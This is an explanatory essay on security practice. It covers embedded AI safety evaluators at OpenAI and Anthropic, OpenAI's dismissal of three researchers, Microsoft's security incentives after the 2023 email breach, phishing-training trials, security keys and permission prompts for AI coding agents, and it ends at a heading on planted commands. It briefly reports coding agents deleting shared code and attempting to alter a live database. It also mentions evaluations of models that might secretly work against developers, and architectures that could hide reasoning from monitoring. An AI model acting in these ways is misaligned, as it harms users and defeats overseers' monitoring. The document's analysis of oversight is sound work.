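On 2 November, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. Days earlier, Cathedral had said that it broke into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. OpenAI had not said when the sprint would begin, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). OpenAI made the announcement after Reuters asked it to comment on the employees' warnings, so the coming story may have influenced the timing, though OpenAI probably began arranging the sprint with its outside partner before Reuters contacted it.

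Sprints can clear a backlog but do little to prevent a new one, because engineers then return to product work and start granting permissions and modifying tools again. OpenAI says it wants to turn the sprint into a continuous process in which AI agents do more of the routine searching and repair. This might also reduce the burden on staff, but a person still has to decide whether a researcher may keep access that an agent flags as excessive.

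### The September pledges on outside access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. They would have credentials, laptops, entry to the offices and the use of internal tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a great idea and said his company would do the same, at a time when OpenAI was restricting its own employees' access.

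After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that week with a public warning, staff at several companies urged executives to pause development until better safeguards existed, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Some of them formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments".

The pledges nevertheless surprised staff at both companies. People close to the companies told El Cronista that little was in place to carry them out. Many employees agreed that development should slow down but feared that a slowdown could put their jobs at risk. Some feared that evaluators would compromise the security of the companies' most valuable technology. One person described the plan as a source of conflict.

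People who feared leaks may still have cared about safety. OpenAI's employees had warned for years that too many people had access to too much information, and the company was now proposing to give outsiders more access. Executives had also announced the practice before anyone had decided what evaluators could read, whom they could question, or how engineers should answer questions about secret projects.

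### The case for access and the security objection

Outside testers have traditionally received a finished or nearly finished model and reported on how it behaved. They learn little this way about what happened during training or inside the company. An embedded evaluator can examine training records, check whether monitoring works, and ask the engineers what worries them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

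OpenAI accepts much of this argument. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a company post saying that deep access helps assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Some evidence also supports the argument. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents and found several weaknesses that the company says it has since patched. Anthropic's staff found the fourth hacking incident only while collecting records for METR, so preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the review begins.

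Access is of limited use without time to study the material. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach involved three researchers and six days on OpenAI's premises. The researchers had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

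The security objection is equally serious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies fear evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. Some secrets are simple enough to remember, such as a design choice that makes a model much cheaper to train, so confiscating an evaluator's laptop would not protect them. Six evaluators would add only 0.2% to a company of 3,000 people, but they might see more than most employees do. They might also work with several competitors over the years, which few employees can do at once.

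One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of secrets passing between companies, but it would also make evaluations harder to staff, because few people have the experience. Another measure would have the company's employees observe evaluators at work. This can discourage evaluators from copying secrets, but it can also discourage engineers from admitting problems.

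The conflict is clearest with Slack. An evaluator who can search the messages might find a warning that never reached an official record. But the 2023 hacker found details about GPT-4 on Slack. A company could let evaluators search Slack only on company machines, limit the search to agreed subjects, and log every query. Neither side would be completely satisfied, since an important message may fall outside the agreed subjects and even a limited search can turn up a trade secret.

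Access is hardest to settle when information is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a model's danger. Someone familiar with past dealings between companies and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A general rule cannot settle these arguments, because secrecy and disclosure both serve a legitimate purpose.

### What evaluators may see and publish

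The right to publish was also in dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

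Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

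On 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also asked its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This request matters because staff who are allowed to talk to an evaluator may still wonder whether a manager would approve.

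Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Starting an unfamiliar evaluator at the lowest level is a reasonable response to concerns about security, but Anthropic decides which evaluators move up.

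OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of its summer pilot, Anthropic's agreement and Apollo's four-month assessment.

| | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two | Six | Six |
| Access | Internal code and documentation, with an escort on site | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
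| Conversations with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own findings, without a company veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI may request them, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

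The pilot's terms gave the public little to judge. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes. An earlier METR evaluation, of GPT-5, shows how a company can keep information confidential without leaving readers to guess what was withheld. Lucas Sato of METR listed the kinds of material removed from that report and said the redactions had not affected its conclusions. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations, and Apollo's terms partly meet that expectation.

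Anthropic excluded model architecture, a model's internal design, because it considered the risk of a leak high. This protects one of the company's most valuable assets. But a new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken the chain-of-thought monitoring that companies use to detect dangerous behaviour. Without seeing the design, METR could still compare what a model writes with what it does, but it would find it harder to warn Anthropic before the company had trained such a model.

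OpenAI's November terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Von Arx said that none of the four organisations can read the company's Slack, and she thought only two could talk to employees. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, replied that the organisations would have deep access to the tools and models most important for checking the company's safety claims. OpenAI also said that embedded evaluation has no settled standards, that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

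A more basic limitation is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo will assess whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The four may learn a lot about the models without learning, for example, whether responders pause an activity after a severe alert.

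In both programmes, the evaluators depend on the company they evaluate. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the inspectors regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot choose its inspectors or negotiate what they may read. David Krueger, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that governments should set the level of access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the industry will probably need a binding requirement, because most outside organisations have far less access than the least-trusted full-time employee.

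Critics also question the evaluators' own connections. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has said METR is not independent because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and that its staff must declare conflicts of interest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says an earlier pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, even though companies could not veto publication. Freedom to publish is also less useful when a company has limited what the evaluator can find.

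### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A week before OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, its security staff called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach.

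On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Balesni had been arguing inside the company that AI developers should agree not to pursue such designs. He says he discussed his proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, with OpenAI's permission, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the article.

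OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its investigators found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The three deny ever sharing confidential information outside OpenAI and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through unapproved channels. He regards disappearing messages as a basic security precaution. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said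 the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI's research leaders publicly agree that companies should preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning, so the researchers' views on this don't obviously explain their dismissal. But OpenAI has not publicly shown what information they mishandled, and the disappearing messages make it harder to establish what they said. Wang's account also suggests a failure of access control, since an employee says she asked to see less and the company did nothing.

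There is only limited evidence that the dismissals could make colleagues less willing to share concerns. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He was well placed to hear this, but he is in a dispute with OpenAI, and the colleagues he heard from were probably those who sympathised with him.

An engineer who is worried about a training run may not know whether the concern involves a trade secret, and could lose their job by guessing wrong. If OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer to speak to Apollo, approaching Apollo's assessors would also bring the conversation to OpenAI's attention. Some employees would find that reassuring because it gives them a permitted route, but others would not raise their concern with anyone.

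The effect could also be small. Staff at several companies, including Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had spoken publicly about AI's dangers in September, and the three dismissals may have made some of their colleagues more determined. An anonymous survey could show whether employees had recently held back a concern, and why, but without one from before the dismissals, it would be hard to separate their effect from reluctance that already existed.

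Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI's rules would need to name the approved messaging apps, explain how to raise a concern that involves secret information, and say whether an employee can speak to an auditor without a manager finding out. An engineer could then report a danger without breaking the security policy.

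## Microsoft's decision to tie security to pay and reviews

In May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company also added security to every employee's performance review and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly changed rules and reassigned people, while Microsoft also tried to change staff's incentives to follow the rules.

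### The 2023 breach and the government's review

A month before Nadella's instruction, a US government review had severely criticised Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service in May and June 2023. They entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

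The hackers used a stolen signing key to forge the tokens that Microsoft's systems accept as proof that someone has signed in. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw made the key work on business and government accounts too. When the review board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained it.

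Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft's staff did this by hand for the consumer system, but stopped altogether in 2021 after a large cloud outage. The company had not finished building a system to replace the keys automatically, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. Such a decision is easy to make because customers complain about an outage the same day, while an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it.

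The State Department discovered the breach through an alert its staff had written. The alert had produced false positives before, and the activity it flagged could have been normal, but the department investigated anyway. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence.

The review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the breach should never have happened. It noted that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had also gone six months without correcting an inaccurate public explanation of the key's theft. In January 2024, the company had disclosed a separate attack in which Russian state hackers reached sensitive corporate email accounts.

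This is strong evidence about the company's decisions but weaker evidence about its employees' attitudes. None of the seven reasons the review board gave for its verdict concerns what engineers believed or what their managers rewarded. Some engineers may have wanted to finish the automatic system but never been given the time.

The review board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a dated plan for security reforms and hold leaders at all levels accountable for it. It also advised the company to create internal incentives for security and to consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved.

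### The order and the incentives

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella (2024) made security everyone's top priority. He told staff to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying new features or ending support for old systems. SecurityWeek reported that Charlie Bell, the company's security chief, promised to place deputy security officers in product teams and link part of senior pay to security.

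Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* confirms that the company tied the senior leadership team's pay to security performance. It also confirms that security became a "Core Priority" in every employee's review from the financial year that began in July 2024. Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer, told staff in a memo that this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*.

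The company appointed deputy chief information security officers for 13 areas, including Azure, gaming and artificial intelligence. A deputy responsible for an engineering division reports into that division, so the deputy is close to the decisions but probably answers to someone who also has product deadlines to meet. The deputies also sit on a council that reports risks to the chief information security officer, who passes them on to senior leaders and the company's directors.

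Microsoft also said it had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a post from April, described this as 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is equal to about a third of the company's engineers, product managers and designers, who numbered more than 100,000. The total may include many people who each spent part of the week on security, so it does not mean that 34,000 people changed jobs. It may also include some work that their teams would have done anyway.

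### How much pay was at stake

Security first counted towards executive pay in the financial year that ended in June 2025, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Nadella received about $96.5 million, including $84.2 million in share awards and a cash bonus of $9.56 million. Microsoft's directors scored his operational performance at 151.67% of target, and the company's financial results earned 117%. GeekWire does not say how much of the operational score depended on security.

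The bonus formula does allow an upper estimate. Financial results made up 70% of Nadella's bonus and operational performance 30%, according to *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, an article on a German finance site. Those weights imply a target bonus of about $7.5 million:

$7.5 million × (0.7 × 1.17 + 0.3 × 1.5167) ≈ $9.56 million

The operational part therefore paid about $3.4 million, or about 3.5% of Nadella's total pay. If security counted only in that part, it probably determined much less of his pay than that, because the directors also cited his work on AI infrastructure and on adoption of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

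If the directors had scored him at 100% instead of 151.67%, he would have received about $1.2 million less. A 1.4% fall in the value of his share awards would have cost him as much. For Microsoft's other executives, the operational part is half of the bonus, so security could count for more.

The damage from the 2023 breach fell largely on customers, and Microsoft's shares rose by more than 23% in the year GeekWire describes. On these figures, Nadella still had far more to gain from growth than from a good security score. However, a serious breach could also reduce the share price, and a chief executive may care about a poor security score for reasons other than money.

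His pay for the following year fell by about 6%, to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue helped reduce his bonus. Revenue is easy to include in a pay formula because accountants already measure it, whereas directors have to judge whether security has improved.

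### What Microsoft can show has changed

Microsoft publishes many figures on the programme, most recently in a July 2026 post, *Securing our future* (2026), and earlier in its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). Some measure activity, such as training, and others measure changes to its systems. Figures on outcomes, such as fewer or smaller breaches, would matter most to customers.

| Type | Microsoft's figure | Out of what |
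|---|---|---|
| Activity | Over 99% completed mandatory Trust Code training (July 2026) | Full-time employees |
| Activity | 95% completed a course on AI-powered attacks (November 2025) | Employees |
| Changed systems | 99.97% have sign-in that resists phishing (July 2026) | Pairs of a user and a device |
| Changed systems | 83% cannot fetch software packages from unapproved sources (July 2026) | Pipelines, which build and release software |
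| Changed systems | 732,000 resources closed to public access (July 2026) | Not given |
| Changed systems | 1.4 million unused apps removed (July 2026) | Not given |
| Outcomes | No count of breaches or affected customers in the July 2026 post | |

The training figures are the least informative. When a course is compulsory, a 99% completion rate mostly shows that managers chased the people who had not done it. The figure also covers only full-time employees, although an attacker can use a contractor's account too. The company also reported that engineers' sentiment about security had risen by 9 points since February 2024. That may reflect a real change in attitude, but it doesn't show what they did differently.

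The system changes are better evidence because they don't depend on employees' memories, but the percentages still depend on what Microsoft counts. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported phishing-resistant sign-in for 99.6% of employees and devices. The July 2026 figure counts pairs of users and devices, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the change in counting.

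A very high percentage can also leave out the accounts that attackers look for. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* recounts that the Russian hackers got in through an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. It is unclear whether a forgotten account like that would be counted among the pairs of users and devices. Microsoft had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate areas within its cloud) by September 2024, which probably did more to reduce this danger.

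Microsoft also counts how many of its security objectives it has met. In November 2025 it listed five of its 28 objectives as nearing completion, twelve as having made significant progress and none as finished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, ten were in none of these groups more than two and a half years after the programme began.

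All these figures come from Microsoft. The review board had proposed an independent check, in which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would ask the major cloud companies each year which recommended practices they were using. CISA would publish the results and name any company that refused to answer. This would make it harder for a company to report only flattering measures, though it would still measure practices rather than breaches.

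Breach counts would be hard to interpret too. Major breaches are rare, and companies may not discover them for months. Microsoft also says that AI is helping attackers to find weaknesses faster, so the count could rise even if the company's defences had improved. Comparing the details of each breach with those of the 2023 breach would help. In 2023, the hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and a customer noticed first. It would be a clear improvement if Microsoft caught the next intruder itself, within days and before a second customer was affected.

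### Where pay helps and where it doesn't

The main argument for incentives is that they show staff what the company values and give managers a reason to give people time for security work. Automatic key replacement, for example, needed that time and was still unfinished when the hackers struck in 2023. By September 2024 Microsoft had completed it for its public and US government clouds, and had moved the keys into specialised hardware that makes them harder to steal.

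The dates suggest that pay explains only part of the progress. Microsoft added security to employees' performance reviews in July 2024, at most three months before it reported the work complete. Engineers probably did most of the work earlier, in response to the breach, the review and Nadella's order. Pay may matter more in later years, when the breach is no longer fresh and managers want their engineers back, but its effect cannot be separated from that of Microsoft's other measures using the published figures. No comparable group of Microsoft divisions received the order without the incentives.

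The main argument against tying security to pay and reviews is that it can lead employees to comply only on paper. Microsoft acknowledges a related problem in its September 2024 report, writing that developers whose productivity suffers under a security requirement "will tend to 'work-around'" it. An engineer can complete the training, write a paragraph about security for the annual review, and still avoid a slow control when a deadline is close, and the reviewer might never find out.

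Executive pay can have the same problem. Microsoft's directors gave Nadella an operational score of more than 150% for one year. After that year ended, the company still could not list any of its 28 security objectives as finished. The score covered much besides security, and good progress may deserve a reward before a long project is complete. But a high score is evidence that the directors were satisfied, and outsiders can't use it to tell how secure the company is.

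Microsoft responded to workarounds by making the secure method easier. It calls this a "paved path", meaning a recommended set of tools that should save engineers time as well as protect the company. For example, employees often need a separate tenant to try out software. Microsoft built a system that creates these quickly, gives them secure settings from the start and strictly limits how long they last. Engineers have less reason to set up insecure tenants themselves, and fewer old ones will be left for hackers to find.

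By September 2024, 85% of the production pipelines for Microsoft's commercial cloud used centrally managed templates. Under the compliance budget model, this should work better than urging employees to comply. Incentives still have a role, since someone has to assign engineers to build the easier method. They seem better suited to managers, who can do that, than to employees who can only choose between a slow tool and a missed deadline.

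### The 2002 memo

Microsoft had given its staff almost the same order in 2002, when its co-founder, Bill Gates, emailed the whole workforce about security under the name Trustworthy Computing. When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The review board quoted this email in 2024 and concluded that the company had drifted away from it.

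In 2002 Microsoft halted development of its core software platforms, including Windows. It did not do so for the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), so Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's claim that the initiative is the largest security engineering effort in history. The article still considers Microsoft sincere about improving, though it is sceptical of the marketing and notes that the company was rushing to add AI to its products at the same time.

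A halt, such as Anthropic's freeze on training environments, settles the conflict between features and security for everyone at once. Nadella's instruction instead requires each manager to notice the conflict and accept the delay, often while competing teams keep releasing features. Tying pay and reviews to security is meant to reduce what managers lose by accepting that delay. It has to keep doing so for years, whereas a halt only needs to hold for a short time.

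The 2002 campaign did have a lasting effect. In 2004 Microsoft required the whole company to follow its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of steps for designing and testing software, and the policy was still in force 20 years later. Yet Microsoft had been following the policy for 17 years when it stopped replacing the signing keys. The policy may well have prevented many ordinary flaws, but it did not ensure that someone finished the automatic system or noticed that a key due to retire in March 2021 was still valid two years later.

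## Phishing training, security keys and permission prompts

A company can ask its staff to be careful every time, or it can change the system so that less depends on their care. Phishing, in which messages lure people to fake login pages, is a good case for comparing the two approaches because companies can send staff harmless imitations and count who clicks, as many already do. An employee who clicks usually lands on a page that explains the trick. Security specialists call this embedded training.

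### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a randomised trial of embedded training at UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre. The centre sent its staff imitation phishing emails in eight separate months between January and October 2023, using ten different messages. The final data covered 19,789 employees, each randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

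The training made a small difference. Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the training groups, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The training groups include everyone assigned to training, even employees who never clicked and so never saw a training page. The gap therefore measures the benefit of running the programme, which is what a company deciding whether to pay for one needs to know, and not the benefit of reading the page.

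The choice of email affected click rates much more than the training did. A message about resetting an Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about a change in holiday policy got 30.8%. A security team that happened to send emails that were easier to recognize as phishing each month could report steady progress even if nobody had learned anything. By the eighth month, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once.

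A reduction of this size does little to protect the organisation as a whole, because an attacker may need only one person to make a mistake. Suppose a team of 20 receives a phishing email, and each person decides independently whether to click. If each has a 14% chance of clicking, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. At 12%, the chance is still 92%.

Staff spent little time on the training. Depending on the format, they closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, and the median time on the page was between 0 and 10 seconds. They completed only 24% of sessions. Some of the zero-second times may come from browsers that block the timing software, but that would not explain why so few people finished. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason either, since people completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones. Ho and colleagues think staff treat security as secondary to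 the work they opened their email to do, which fits the idea of a compliance budget.

An annual online security course, compulsory for all employees and much of which covered phishing, did no better. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had not done it for over a year. The centre did not randomise when employees took the course, so this comparison is weaker than the one for embedded training, but a useful course should have made some detectable difference.

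### Training and warnings in the ETH Zurich study

An earlier and longer experiment found that embedded training made employees slightly worse at avoiding phishing. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight imitation phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A randomly chosen half were sent to a training page if they fell for one. The company also randomly varied whether the emails carried a warning that they looked suspicious.

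| What employees received | Clicks | Approximate share of emails clicked |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| A short warning | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| A detailed warning that listed the reasons | 1,289 | 3.3% |
| No training page | 3,087 | 5.2% |
| A training page after a mistake | 3,593 | 6.1% |

The warning rows and the training rows describe the same employees, divided in different ways.

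The page may have given people a false sense of security. Among respondents to a later questionnaire who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is based on few responses.

Why training was slightly harmful in one trial and slightly helpful in the other is unclear. Ho and colleagues suggest the format was responsible, because the ETH company used a plain web page, and San Diego employees who completed several plain pages later clicked more. But employees could complete several pages only if they kept making mistakes, so they may have been more likely to click anyway. The San Diego groups who received plain pages also did better than the control group on at least eight of the ten emails. The safest reading of the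 two trials is that voluntary embedded training has close to no effect.

At one company, warnings on imitation phishing emails reduced clicks by about two thirds. The warnings appeared when employees were deciding whether to trust an email, so employees didn't have to remember a lesson from months before. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The company put warnings only on its own imitation emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also mark some harmless emails, and people who see many false warnings tend to stop noticing them, an effect psychologists call habituation.

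Lain and colleagues also tested a button that the company added for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. Software sorted the reports on other emails, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day to check by hand. The researchers estimate that if 100 people receive the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 will report it. One quick report can be enough for the IT department to remove the email from everyone's inbox, whereas training has to work on each person separately.

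### The evidence that some training helps

Most earlier studies found that phishing training works. Many were laboratory studies of volunteers who paid attention to the material. In one, described by Ho and colleagues, participants spent 15 minutes on it. These studies are reasonable evidence that people can learn to recognise phishing, but employees who close the training page after a few seconds won't learn much from it.

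Several workplace studies without a control group also found that clicks fell over time, but the later emails could have been less convincing. Siadati and others studied a company with 19,000 employees and used a statistical model to adjust for the emails people had received. They concluded that training helped people spot persuasive ones. This is better evidence than a simple fall in clicks, though not as good as random assignment.

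The most encouraging result in the San Diego trial came from interactive training, in which people answered questions about an example email. Among staff offered this format, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who had not. The people who completed sessions may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues argue that those who completed a plain page should then have done better too, and they didn't. This is some evidence that the questions taught people something, although different people may have finished each format because the interactive one took more effort. If everyone gained as much, a 14% click rate would fall to between 11% and 12%.

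*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by Lain and others at ETH Zurich, examined which part of the training makes it effective. According to Ho and colleagues, it found that training could reduce clicks slightly. Emails that only warned staff of consequences for failing a future test worked equally well, so most of the benefit may come from the reminder. Making the training compulsory or rewarding people for it did not seem to make it more effective. A company could get much of the same benefit from an occasional short email, which would burden its staff less.

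### How a security key works

Instead of teaching people to recognise every fake login page, a company can make a stolen password insufficient for logging in. A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a computer, that the user touches when logging in. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, a 2016 paper from Google, describe how it works:

1. When someone registers the key with a website, the key creates a pair of linked codes for that site. One stays secret, and the site stores the other.
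2. At each login, the site sends a new random message. The browser passes this to the key, together with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. If the address matches the registered one and the user touches the key, the key uses the secret code to sign the message.
4. The site uses its stored code to check the signature, and lets the user in if it is valid.

A fake login page has a different address from the real one, so a security key produces no signature for it, however convincing the page looks. The employee may still type a password, but the thief cannot log in with that alone. Many companies instead use one-time codes, which the user reads from a phone or another device. These help too, but people can be tricked into giving away a code, just as they can with a password.

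A security key protects only the login. In the ETH experiment, three of the eight emails carried an attachment meant to get the employee to run a small program, which a key would not have prevented. A key also doesn't stop someone from paying a false invoice.

### Google's switch to security keys

Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees, about two each on average. Lang and colleagues found that logging in was much faster with a key than with a one-time code. Most employees had a tiny key that stayed in the computer, so they only had to touch it. In the period studied, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none failed with keys. These figures come from authentication records covering a short period, only two days for employees' login times. They may over-represent people who log in often and so have the most practice.

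The keys also reduced the work of Google's support staff. Requests for help rose slightly as the rollout expanded and then fell, and Google's support organisation estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. Yubico, which sells the keys, claims that support incidents fell by 92%, but that figure is not in the text of Google's paper. The paper's data have a gap from when Google changed its support system. They also divide requests by the total number of employees, so keys would have produced few requests early on simply because few people had one. The end of the period is more informative because the vast majority of staff used keys by then. One-time codes still generated more requests, though the last people to switch may have had unusual problems.

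In July 2018, Google said that it had had no account takeovers through phishing since it switched to security keys (Silicon Republic, *Why have physical security keys slashed phishing incidents at Google?*, 2018). The company then had more than 85,000 employees. To judge how much the keys helped, we would need to know how many takeovers there had been before. Suppose phishing had previously led to an average of one a year. Google would then have had about a 22% chance of going 18 months without one even if the keys did nothing. If the average had been ten a year, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

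The end of the "before" period is also unclear. Krebs on Security (2018) reports that Google employees relied on codes from a phone app before 2017, but Google's paper shows that most had switched to keys by late 2015. Google may have improved its email filters and monitoring over the same years, and no group of similar employees kept the old system for comparison. Lang and colleagues, who helped build the keys, acknowledge that the security benefit is hard to quantify because it consists of attacks that did not happen.

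The case for keys is still stronger than these before-and-after numbers alone would make it, because anyone can examine the design and see why a password typed into a fake page is not enough for an attacker to log in. Training pages can't be checked this way, since their effect depends on what thousands of people remember.

Adoption was also easier because Google stopped giving new employees the old devices, which made keys the default. The company paid for the hardware, and staff could log in faster. A more secure method that added 20 seconds to every login might have met the resistance that security departments usually complain about.

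### Permission prompts for AI coding agents

AI coding agents raise the same choice between relying on people to be careful and changing the system. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. It was designed to ask the developer's permission before changing a file or running most commands. The reason to ask is that agents sometimes take actions the developer didn't intend. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, one agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change a live database.

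Each permission request takes only a moment to answer, but a developer may receive dozens or hundreds a day. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

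A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and ten are dangerous. A perfectly careful developer would reject those ten and approve the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%. A developer who approved every request without reading it would have a rate only one percentage point higher, despite allowing all ten dangerous actions.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, which shows that they don't approve everything automatically. But a plan can be wrong in many ways unrelated to safety, so people may reject more plans because more of them need changing.

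### A test with planted commands

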